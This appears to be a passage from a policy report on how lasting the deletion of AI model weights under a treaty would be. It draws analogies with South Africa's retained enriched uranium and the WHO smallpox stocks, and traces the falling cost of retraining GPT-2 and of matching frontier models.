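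South Africa kept the uranium, which technicians melted down and cast into ingots. BusinessTech's *South Africa refuses to let go of its nuclear explosives* (2015) describes a report that roughly 220 kg remained in a former silver vault at the Pelindaba research center, enough for about half a dozen bombs. Polity's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) reports that a government minister confirmed in 2024 that the country still had a stockpile and had declared it to the IAEA, but said the level of enrichment was classified.

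If the ingots are enriched to close to 93%, producing them took about 44,000 separative work units (SWU). South Africa's enrichment process was extremely inefficient, using some 10,000 kWh per SWU according to the World Nuclear Association, so the ingots may represent over 400 million kWh of electricity. A future government that wanted bombs would have to rebuild the workshops and find people who could make weapons, but it could skip enrichment. The safeguards would probably alert other countries if the government removed the uranium, but they would not slow the remaining work.

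The closest AI equivalent would be for a state to shut down a model and leave its weights in a sealed vault for inspectors to check. The inspectors would notice a broken seal, but the state could run the model the same day, just as it could with a hidden copy.

### How quickly enrichment got cheaper

Enrichment also got cheaper. The first commercial-scale plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. The World Nuclear Association estimates that diffusion took about 2,400 kWh per SWU, and that US enrichment plants used 7% of the country's electricity at the height of the Cold War. Gas centrifuges, which came into use in the 1960s, spin the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Centrifuges need only about 50 kWh per SWU.

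The energy needed per SWU fell by a factor of 48, or about 5.6 halvings. The last diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, shut in 2013 after 60 years, leaving the whole industry on centrifuges. Spread over those 60 years, the fall amounts to one halving about every 11 years. Holdren's higher figure for centrifuges, 100 to 150 kWh, gives a halving time of 13 to 15 years.

Both estimates make the decline look steadier than it was. Nearly all of it came from one change of technology, and the old plants took decades to close. Lasers may bring the next change, but their development has been slow. The United States spent about $2 billion on one laser process before abandoning it, and the company developing another hopes to have a commercial plant by 2030.

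Prices have not fallen steadily either. The World Nuclear Association gives spot prices of $160 per SWU in 2010, $60 in March 2016 and $92 in March 2022. Between 2010 and 2016 the price halved about every four years, mainly because of a glut. Demand fell after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and operators kept their centrifuges spinning because stopping and restarting them is expensive. From 2010 to 2022, the price fell at a rate that would halve it in about 15 years, without adjusting for inflation.

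If the energy needed per SWU halves every 11 years, a state that destroyed its uranium and changed its mind three years later would still need about 82% as much energy per SWU to replace it. After the same three years, the model in the earlier example, whose retraining cost halves every six months, could be retrained for less than 2% of the original cost.

The gap exists mainly because enrichment has no equivalent of software progress. In the formula for retraining cost, a, the yearly factor for software progress, would equal 1 for bomb-grade uranium. The concentrations of uranium-235 determine the 202 SWU in Holdren's example, whatever the technology, so better machines can only make each SWU cheaper.

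Better bomb designs are the closest equivalent to software progress, because they reduce the material a bomb needs. Holdren estimates that a simple design needs around 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium and a more complex one about half that. Even if the IAEA's critics are right that a bomb needs only an eighth of the agency's "significant quantity", the requirement would have halved only three times in the whole history of nuclear weapons.

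Centrifuges harmed arms control more by making enrichment plants smaller than by making enriched uranium cheaper. Enriching a significant quantity of uranium took about 13 million kWh by diffusion and takes about 270,000 kWh by centrifuge. Centrifuge plants are also economic on a much smaller scale, and both changes make them easier for a state to hide. Better training algorithms would make a secret AI project easier to hide too, because it would need fewer chips.

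### Can a state forget how to build a bomb?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in the 1990s that losing the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, like destroying the material, can make disarmament last. They meant tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down.

In their summary for The Independent, they point out that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected trouble producing the uranium and plutonium but not turning them into a bomb. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. If such skills pass mainly from one practitioner to the next, they could be lost after a generation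 without weapons work. A later government would then have to reinvent much of what its predecessors knew, even with all their documents.

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, including its materials and institutions. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, from Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes a paper in which Christopher Ford warns that a former nuclear state may find weapons design "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence".

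The Livermore experiment is evidence against their view, since its three physicists had no experience to draw on. MacKenzie and Spinardi could fairly answer that it tested only knowledge that people can write down, because the physicists never had to machine a part or assemble a weapon. A stronger objection to their view, made in the New Paradigms Forum essay, is that rebuilding would be much easier than the first attempt. Anyone rebuilding a bomb would already know that one can work, which the Manhattan Project did not. Skill is also of little use without the many other things a new nuclear state needs. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists these as including fissile material, processing plants, money, and institutions that can run a large construction project.

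The argument probably holds better for advanced warheads than for crude bombs like South Africa's, and a government that rearmed in a crisis might settle for crude ones. Forgetting is also slow, so it might add to the delay in rearming thirty years after disarmament but would hardly matter after three years, when most of the designers would still be of working age.

Training a frontier model also takes tacit knowledge, and David Luan's estimate of fewer than 150 trusted people suggests that this knowledge is scarce. But AI researchers could stay in practice much more easily than weapons designers. A weapons designer whose laboratory closes has almost nowhere else to do the work, while researchers who train smaller, permitted models use many of the same skills every day. A treaty that deleted the largest models but allowed smaller-scale research would therefore preserve the knowledge, and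 the research would keep reducing the cost of retraining.

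## Smallpox virus stocks: destruction when the object can be rebuilt from information

Companies make DNA to order, and scientists have rebuilt several viruses from published genetic sequences, whereas someone who knows exactly what goes into a nuclear bomb still needs the uranium. Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). In 1996 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) resolved to destroy the last declared samples. Two governments still have them, and the virus's full genetic sequence is now public.

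### Thirty years of postponement

WHO's members declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The last known cases had occurred two years earlier in Birmingham, England, where a photographer at a medical school caught the disease and died. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their stocks or sent them to one of two sites. One collection is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is now at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia.

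WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) lists the first missed deadlines. In 1990 a committee of experts recommended destroying both stocks by the end of 1993, but scientists objected and the date passed. The committee then proposed June 1995, and WHO's Executive Board postponed the decision. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where all member states meet, chose 30 June 1999. In 1998 WHO asked its 191 members for their views. Of the 79 that replied, 74 wanted destruction, one opposed it and four were undecided.

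The two states that held the virus wanted to keep it. The Assembly moved the destruction date to 2002, and in December 1999 WHO's advisers said research should "under no circumstances" continue beyond the end of 2002. But the research was not finished in time, and the resolution in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorized "further, temporary, retention". Third World Network reported that African governments later proposed 30 June 2010 as a new date. According to Lim's *WHA AGREES ON “MAJOR REVIEW” OF SMALLPOX VIRUS RESEARCH* (2007), the Assembly instead banned genetic engineering of the virus and ordered a review of the research, so that in 2011 it could try to agree on a date.

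In 2011 the United States and Russia asked the World Health Assembly to wait five more years before discussing a date for destroying the smallpox virus stocks. Many other countries wanted the stocks destroyed as soon as possible. After two days of argument the Assembly postponed the decision for three years, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples* (2011). It also reaffirmed that the stocks should eventually be destroyed. In 2014 it asked for advice on DNA synthesis, and in 2016 it postponed the subject until 2019.

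The 1996 resolution made postponement easier because it only recommended destruction and required another Assembly decision before the stocks could be destroyed. The United States and Russia could therefore reopen the question at each deadline, and they lost nothing by waiting. An AI treaty that set a date for deletion but left the final decision to a later meeting would let the owners of the models delay in the same way.

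### Why destroy the virus, and why keep it

The main argument for destruction is that the virus could escape. Routine vaccination has stopped, and the WHO report *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) estimated that about 3.6 billion people, everyone under 40, had never had the vaccine. Both laboratories have good safety records on paper, but in 2019 a gas explosion in a part of VECTOR away from the virus injured a worker.

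Supporters of destruction also doubt that anyone still needs the live virus. Independent experts who reviewed the research for WHO in 2010 found no essential public health purpose in keeping it. Geoffrey Smith, the Cambridge virologist who chaired WHO's committee on smallpox research, told the 2015 meeting that staff could keep up their skills by working with related viruses. Several members of the advisory group argued that if governments refused to destroy this virus, nobody would ever destroy any other dangerous pathogen.

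The case for keeping the virus depends mostly on drugs and diagnostic tests. In July 2018 US regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that a few months later most members of its research committee saw no need for live virus to develop safer vaccines, beyond studies already approved, and that members were divided over whether diagnostic tests required it. Most thought that developers of antiviral drugs still needed live virus, and the committee particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. WHO's 2025 progress report lists two approved drugs, but doctors had seen resistance to tecovirimat in rare cases, and the committee recommended developing more drugs. Outbreaks of mpox, a disease caused by a related virus, had given it another reason to continue the research.

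The drugs are a benefit, and destroying the virus stocks in the 1990s, as some advocated, would have prevented some of that research. But research as a reason for keeping the stocks has no obvious end, because there is always a better drug to look for. An exemption that let states keep a powerful AI model for safety research would probably have no obvious end either.

Forgotten samples complicate both positions. In 2014 staff at a US government facility found 16 old vials labeled variola or otherwise suspicious. Six contained live virus, including one strain scientists had not seen before. WHO representatives later watched all the samples being destroyed. Opponents of destruction take such finds as evidence that other stocks exist and that the world needs better drugs. Supporters can reply that keeping the official stocks did not prevent the find. Nobody has checked other countries' declarations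 that they hold no virus, as Kathleen Sebelius, then the US health secretary, pointed out in 2011. A hidden vial matters more than a hidden kilogram of uranium because a laboratory can grow more virus from it.

### How the genome changed sides in the debate

In 1996, scientists' knowledge of the smallpox genome was a reason to destroy the virus. The Independent's *World to be rid of smallpox 'by 2000'* reported that scientists were confident they had the full genetic blueprint and so no longer needed the virus itself. On the 1999 expert committee, five members wanted to destroy the live stocks, two wanted to destroy them eventually after a review, and two wanted to keep them, but all nine wanted both laboratories to keep cloned DNA from the virus.

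Cheaper DNA synthesis made that information a possible means of recreating the virus. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by a network of health activists, calls it ironic that destroying the stocks in 1996 would have prevented the problem, because nobody had sequenced the virus by then. The Independent's report suggests that 1996 was already too late. Members of the 2015 advisory group argued, more defensibly, that keeping the stocks after 1980 allowed scientists to sequence the virus and publish the result.

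WHO convened two groups in 2015 to answer the Assembly's question about synthesis. The first, a scientific working group, concluded that people could now recreate variola. It considered the work complex and very unlikely to happen by accident, since it would take deliberate, sustained effort. But DNA was getting cheaper and the skills were spreading, so more institutions and individuals, including some with malicious intent, would be able to do it. In the group's words, "the risk of smallpox re-emerging can never be fully eradicated." The second, an advisory group, met two months later and agreed that even if the two laboratories destroyed their stocks, "the act of destruction is not irrevocable."

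The WHO report also notes two limits on rebuilding the virus from its sequence. The laboratories had not sequenced all their samples, and nobody could rebuild a strain whose sequence was unknown. Rebuilding was also slow. With the technology of 2015, laboratories that no longer had live virus would have needed months or years to make a new reference sample. In arms-control terms, destruction would have added some breakout time, though less with each improvement in synthesis.

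The advisory group urged WHO to tighten its rules, and WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016) reports that the research committee revised them the following January. The revised rules forbid any attempt to produce live variola from DNA and bar all laboratories except the two official ones from holding more than 20% of the genome.

### Horsepox

On 2 March 2017 Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a US company, announced that it was developing a smallpox vaccine from horsepox, a relative of variola that scientists had considered extinct for decades. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, explains that researchers at the University of Alberta had recreated the virus for Tonix. They used DNA ordered from a supplier and the sequence of a sample taken from a Mongolian horse in 1976. The work reportedly cost about $100,000.

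In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans, the two scientists who did the experiments, describe horsepox as the largest virus that anyone had assembled. They think it shows that probably any virus could be synthesized, and they accept that a method for assembling horsepox could also be used for variola. In their view, synthetic biology therefore undermines the whole approach of securing a virus by locking up the known samples.

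Other scientists disagreed about how much had changed. In *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018) considers the concern valid but sees "no major change" in the likelihood that smallpox will return. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* argues that the published horsepox paper removed uncertainties for anyone who wanted to make smallpox. It quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on WHO's research committee, who said the horsepox paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Koblentz doubts that the work was worth the risk because he finds the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case even weaker.

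Thiel is probably right about feasibility, since WHO's experts had reached the same conclusion two years before the announcement. The horsepox work mattered more because it demonstrated the synthesis and showed what it cost. That figure is what an experienced university laboratory paid to make a related virus, so it is not an estimate of the cost of making smallpox. A newcomer would also have to pay for much that the laboratory already had.

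### What destruction would still achieve

Sebelius argued in *The New York Times* in 2011 that destroying the stocks would be "merely a symbolic act", because undeclared stocks might exist and someone with the right tools could make the virus from its published genome. In the same article she called destruction "an irrevocable action" that the world should not take yet.

These two claims seem to contradict each other, but each can be true of different people. When asked at the 2015 meeting whether the samples could be recreated after destruction, CDC and VECTOR both replied that WHO's rules prohibited them from doing it. Destruction would therefore be close to permanent for a laboratory that follows the rules, but only an inconvenience for someone who ignores them. This is a problem for any agreement based on destruction, and it's the best argument for keeping the stocks.

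The opposite inference is that destruction still removes two dangers. The first is that a thief or a future government with access to a freezer would have live virus at once, whereas someone with only the sequence would face a long project that others might notice. The second is an accident at one of the two laboratories. Faster and cheaper synthesis makes removing the first danger less useful, but it doesn't affect the second, because a laboratory can't release a virus it doesn't have. Supporters of retention would answer that the risk of an accident is already small if the laboratories are as safe as WHO's inspectors have found.

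Destruction could also support a simple legal rule that nobody may possess the virus. Two laboratories now hold it lawfully, so an investigator who finds variola elsewhere may have to establish whether it came from an authorized source and who approved the transfer. If no lawful stock existed, any sample would be evidence of a violation, whether somebody had stolen it, hidden it since the 1970s or made it from DNA. The investigator would not have to determine which, and might not be able to, because a recreated virus with the same genome as a natural one would be indistinguishable from it, as the 2015 group noted. The rule would also make it harder for a government to defend a secret program as the kind of research that the United States and Russia already do.

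The rule would need exceptions. Staff who find an old vial in a storeroom should report it, but they may not if possession alone makes them criminals. Doctors treating a new outbreak would also need to handle samples.

A bigger problem is that destroying the stocks would not itself outlaw possession of the virus. The 1999 committee recommended treating deliberate release as a crime, which is much narrower than a ban on possession. WHO's later rules on holding and synthesizing variola DNA are recommendations that governments are supposed to put into national law. The 2015 group thought it unlikely that any had done so, and some members wanted sanctions for violations. Governments could also ban possession today and exempt the two laboratories. Destroying the stocks would make such a ban simpler and fairer, but the ban's effectiveness would depend mostly on inspections and penalties.

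### The stocks in 2026

Both stocks still exist, and no date is currently set for destroying them. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* states that the committee now advises by consensus that the stocks be kept for research on both smallpox and mpox. The Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans to review it in 2029, or sooner if needed. The agenda for its May 2026 meeting, as listed by the People's Health Movement, had no separate item on the stocks.

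The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, as CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced. In a March letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), a group of senators asked whether the government would still accept WHO's authority to inspect the American stock. They also asked how CDC would check on the Russian stock, since CDC staff had taken part in inspections there. They warned that if the United States stopped complying, Russia might do the same.

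WHO's inspectors still visited the Atlanta laboratory, from 27 April to 1 May, and WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing that needed immediate correction. They had visited VECTOR the previous November, according to WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*. So inspections have continued despite the withdrawal so far, but they now depend on the consent of a government that has left WHO and still has the virus.

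### Genomes and weights

A genome sequence and a file of model weights are both information that can be copied exactly. But a laboratory that rebuilds variola from its sequence gets the same virus, whereas retraining a deleted model yields only an equivalent one. Destroying the vials while the genome stays online is therefore more like switching off the computers that run a model and keeping the file. Deleting every copy of the weights would also destroy the information needed to restore the same model. This difference may not matter much to the parties to an AI treaty, but it would affect how they write a ban on possession. A ban on variola can refer to a known sequence, but a ban on the deleted file would not cover a retrained equivalent, so the treaty would have to define the forbidden models by their capabilities or by the compute used to train them.

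## GPT-2: what retraining one model has cost since 2019

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion weights. Nobody has deleted GPT-2, but programmers keep training equivalents from scratch and publishing what they spent. These figures are the clearest public record of how the cost of retraining a model to a fixed capability falls.

### From $43,000 to about $40

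Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) that GPT-2's original training run cost about $43,000. His estimate assumes 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours, at the rental price at the time of $8 per chip per hour. This is what a customer would have paid to rent the chips for that run, not what OpenAI actually paid, and it excludes staff and earlier experiments.

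In 2024 Karpathy matched GPT-2 for $672 with a program called llm.c. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses a 2024 rental price of $3.44 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At that price, $672 pays for about a day on a server with eight H100s. In January 2026 Karpathy's next program, nanochat, matched GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on an eight-chip server, which cost $73 at $24 an hour.

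The training time fell further within weeks. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the largest single saving came from switching to a dataset published by Nvidia, which helped cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The next record, 1.80 hours, used improvements that AI agents found on their own by experimenting on a smaller model. RepoPilot, a website that summarizes public code, lists a time of 1.65 hours from 14 March 2026.

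| Date | Run | Chips and time | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 32 TPU v3, 168 hours | $43,000 | – |
| 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100s, about 24 hours | $672 | HellaSwag |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 | CORE |
| Early March 2026 | nanochat, new dataset | 8 H100s, 2.02 hours | $48 | CORE |
| Mid-March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s, 1.65 hours | $40 | CORE |

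The cost of retraining GPT-2 fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a factor of about 590, or 2.5 a year. Karpathy gives the same yearly figure in a post quoted by Willison (2026). At that rate, the cost halved about every nine months. With the $40 run as the endpoint, it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year and halved about every eight and a half months.

The decline may have sped up. The cost halved six times in the five years to 2024, which is a factor of about 2.3 a year. It then fell by a factor of nine in about two years, or a factor of roughly three a year. But the 2024 and 2026 runs had to pass different tests, which may explain some of the drop between them.

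### How good the match is

In HellaSwag, the test used in 2024, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The 2024 run used training data from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and Gundlach cautions that this data may resemble the test more than GPT-2's data did. If so, the $672 model could be weaker than GPT-2 at other tasks.

The 2026 runs had to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a broader measure that combines 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge, but its scores are noisy. When Karpathy repeated the early March run seven times with identical settings, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven fell short of GPT-2's. The average beat GPT-2's score by less than 0.001. A treaty that defined equivalence by a test like this would need to specify how many runs count, because the same training setup could pass or fail by chance.

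The table also counts only the successful run, not the time spent testing the model. The seven repeats together would have cost about seven times the $48 listed.

### Cheaper computing and better software

Part of the fall from $43,000 to $73 came from using fewer operations, and the rest from paying less for each one. For the original GPT-2, the number of operations is uncertain because OpenAI never said how many times it went through its training data. Gundlach assumes ten passes, or about 100 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the total is

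6 × (1.5 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 9 × 10^20 FLOP.

The nanochat run of January 2026 used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 21 times fewer than the original GPT-2 run. The remaining 28-fold drop in cost must come from a lower price per operation.

That price can fall in two ways. Chips can offer more operations per dollar, or programmers can get closer to a chip's maximum speed. A TPU v3 could do up to 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour. An H100 can do up to about 990 trillion at the 16-bit precision used in the January run, for about $3 an hour. The hardware therefore became about 6.3 times cheaper per operation at full speed. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from better use of the chips: OpenAI's run reached about 11% of their maximum speed, and nanochat's about 50%. Altogether,

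21 × 6.3 × 4.5 ≈ 600.

On these figures, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year and the price of useful compute by about 1.6. Either change alone would have halved the retraining cost about every year and a half. Neither figure is precise. Gundlach thinks the number of passes could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and an error there would change how the fall is divided between the two factors but not the total.

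Gundlach's own breakdown covers 2019 to 2024 and attributes a larger share to hardware. He estimates that operations became 10 to 11 times cheaper, that llm.c used a third as many, and that better use of the chips accounts for the remaining factor of about two. His hardware figure is high mainly because he uses Nvidia's maximum of 1,979 trillion operations a second, which the H100 reaches only at lower precision or with a shortcut that skips zeros.

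Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests splitting the 600-fold fall into factors of 6 from hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizing programs for particular machines, and 8 from better data. He calls himself far from an expert and offers the numbers only as a plausibility check. His hardware figure agrees well with the calculation above. His factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, compared with 21 above, but the difference is within the uncertainty about GPT-2's training. The large share he gives to data is plausible, since OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from web pages linked on Reddit, and later developers put much more work into selecting theirs.

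### Chip prices and rents

Byrnes takes his hardware figure from Epoch AI's estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys grows by 30% a year. At that rate it doubles about every two years and eight months, somewhat longer than the two years Pilz and colleagues reported.

The price of renting the same chip has fallen much more slowly. Gundlach used an H100 price of $3.44 an hour for 2024, and by early 2026 it was about $3, a drop of 13% in roughly two years. These are only two list prices, but they suggest that most of the long-run gain comes from new chips rather than discounts on old ones. If so, a treaty that stopped the production of better chips would remove most of the hardware gain, even if people could still rent existing ones freely.

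Rental prices also vary widely at any one time. Karpathy's *nanochat* project page lists the two-hour run at $48 on an ordinary server but about $15 on a spot instance, which is spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. The spot price is under $1 per chip-hour.

A chip shortage would raise rents and could make retraining more expensive for a while. If the rental price of an H100 doubled to $6 an hour, the $40 run would cost $80. That would cancel about eight or nine months of the usual decline in cost, but the run would still take 1.65 hours. A state that already owned the chips wouldn't pay the higher rent, although it would give up the chance to rent them out.

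### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much software alone can speed up training on the same hardware. Contestants train a small GPT-2 with 124 million weights on eight H100s, as fast as they can, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on web text it did not train on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 equals, on average, the uncertainty of choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

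The contest began in May 2024 with a training time of 45 minutes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time was down to 1.43 minutes. By October it was 39.9 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then reported a run of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the first. At $24 an hour for the server, the cost of a run fell from $18 to less than five cents.

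METR sorted the changes by how original they were. Fairly simple ones, such as adjusting settings or adopting a new software library, contributed a factor of about 21 to the total 31-fold speedup. For example, switching to a new tool for computing attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, gave a 30% speedup. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3, and new inventions only 1.6. The best-known invention is Muon, a method for adjusting the weights at each step, which developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2.

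Gundlach grouped the changes by subject and found that changes to the model's architecture, or how its calculations are arranged, accounted for the most progress. He estimates that almost all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Running the operations faster made training only about 1.1 times faster, probably because the starting program already used the chips well.

Some savings come from choosing the training text more carefully. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* explains that one very long web document could fill a quarter of a training step, so the model learned from too narrow a sample. Contestants now train the model on the beginnings of many different documents at each step.

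Most records after January 2025 cut the training time by less than 5%, according to Brunborg's list. The two largest exceptions came last, when a package of changes cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds and Brunborg's method then cut it to 6.7. Brunborg used the server's idle ordinary processors to build a table of the tokens that follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

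This makes it doubtful that the 6.7-second model is equivalent to the earlier ones. On passages that also appear in the table's source text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, its loss is below 0.2, compared with 3.4 or more for a model without hints. Brunborg notes that most of the gain comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases. But for both kinds of text, the model predicts better partly because it can look things up, which may not help with a task that requires something new. An agreed test based on loss alone would not detect this difference.

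### Two speeds of software progress

The speedrun's times up to March 2026 halved about every four and a half months, much faster than the 1.5-fold yearly fall in compute calculated above would suggest. Much of the gap arose because the contest started with an outdated program. METR found that the first 20 records mostly brought it up to date with published research, so contestants applied years of other people's progress in a few months. From January 2025 to October 2026, excluding Brunborg's run, the time fell by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

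Gundlach therefore spreads the contest's roughly 30-fold gain over all the years since 2019 and gets a factor of about 1.6 a year. Including better data and better use of data raises this to about 2.2, though he considers that addition hard to interpret. METR also cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that training became 707 times faster on fixed hardware, or a factor of about 2.5 a year over seven years. Whitfill's total includes better use of the chips, which Gundlach's 1.6 leaves out because it counts only operations. Their estimates agree fairly well when only operations are counted.

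How quickly the cost of retraining a deleted model falls depends just as much on the developer's starting point. A state that retrains with an outdated program can quickly save a lot by copying published methods, while a leading developer has already used those methods and has to wait for new ones.

### Why a small model may mislead

The $40 cost of retraining GPT-2 in 2026 excludes the work other people have already done to collect better training data, publish the recipe and test the settings. A state retraining a frontier model it had deleted might have to buy or recreate private data, such as examples written by paid experts. It would also have to repeat the later rounds of training, which the nanochat costs don't include.

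Retraining GPT-2 is also a much smaller job. The model fits on one rented server, and the January 2026 run used less than 1/100,000 of the compute that Scher and colleagues list for gpt-oss-120B. A small run avoids most of the work of keeping thousands of chips busy together, and a contestant can repeat it hundreds of times to find a better setting, which nobody can afford to do with a frontier model.

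Some savings found on small models disappear on larger ones. Karpathy found that one setting tuned on a small model was wrong for a bigger one, and concluded that developers should check settings at the size they intend to train. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, expects that some of its tricks will not scale. Conversely, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes several methods that failed in the speedrun because they need more than its roughly 1,500 training steps to start working, and suggests that they might succeed in longer runs.

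There is also evidence that small-scale results often transfer to larger models. Gundlach compared the speedrun's methods on models of 124 million and 1.5 billion weights and found only slightly larger gains on the small one. The changes that AI agents found for nanochat also worked when Karpathy doubled the number of layers. But both comparisons stop at about the size of the original GPT-2, far below today's frontier, and neither includes the improvements whose savings grow strongly with compute. The cost of retraining a frontier model could therefore be halving faster than GPT-2's, which halved every eight or nine months. However, GPT-2's final price leaves out much of what retraining a frontier model would cost.

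## The compute needed to match a frontier model: estimates from 2024 to 2026

About half of the fall in GPT-2's retraining cost comes from needing less compute, and the rest comes from cheaper compute. No similar record exists for frontier models, because hardly anyone can afford to retrain one repeatedly. Researchers instead compare released models, using estimates of the compute used to train each. Their central estimates of how fast the compute needed to match a given model falls range from about 2-fold to about 60-fold a year. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to match when a state deleted it, matching it two years later would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at the lowest rate and 3 × 10^21 at the highest. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things.

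### Catch-up and frontier progress

People use "algorithmic progress" for two different rates. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the compute needed to match a capability that models have already reached falls each year. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods improve the most capable models for a given amount of compute.

Researchers often express frontier progress as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If this year's methods are five times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the old methods. Usually nobody has done the larger run with the old methods, so researchers extrapolate from smaller ones. Catch-up is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

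The catch-up rate is also the one that matters for a deleted model, because a state that wants the model back needs to match an ability somebody has already achieved rather than advance the frontier.

Followers can catch up faster than the frontier advances because they know the goal is reachable, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. If states deleted every model as strong as the leader's under a treaty, followers would lose some of these advantages. Catch-up rates measured while the strongest models were still running may therefore overestimate how quickly a state could retrain such a model after the deletion.

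### A trend fitted to eleven years of models

Pretraining is the first stage of training, on a huge body of text, and post-training covers the later rounds. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated progress in pretraining alone. They gathered results for more than 400 language models on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, and had enough information to analyze 231 of the models. Most of the results came from about 200 papers, and they tested 25 models themselves.

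Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of weights N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues then let N and D count for more in later years:

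N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y0)),

where Y is the year of publication and Y0 a reference year. A model from a later year thus behaves like a larger model with more data from an earlier year. The constants α′ and β′, which the researchers estimated from the 231 models, give the speed of progress.

Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so the two growth rates add up. If effective size doubles every T_N months and effective data every T_D months, effective compute doubles every

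1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D) months.

The researchers estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, it fell about 2.8-fold a year.

The interval is probably too narrow. Using the same method with updated data, Epoch AI gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. For example, if developers with more compute also tend to have better methods, the calculation can't cleanly separate the effect of compute from that of methods. Anson Ho, the study's first author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

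The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of it, including some that let the exponents α and β vary, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred version. The data were therefore compatible with savings that depend on scale, which would make a large difference to the compute needed to match a deleted model.

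### Savings that grow with compute

Models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, at a rate of about 2.8-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind this figure. They took a small transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, swapped out its modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings gave 21.7, but the components together saved only a factor of 7.9 because their benefits overlapped. Adding published estimates for other inventions and for better data brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

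The researchers then trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million to compare the two designs. Many language models were LSTMs before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

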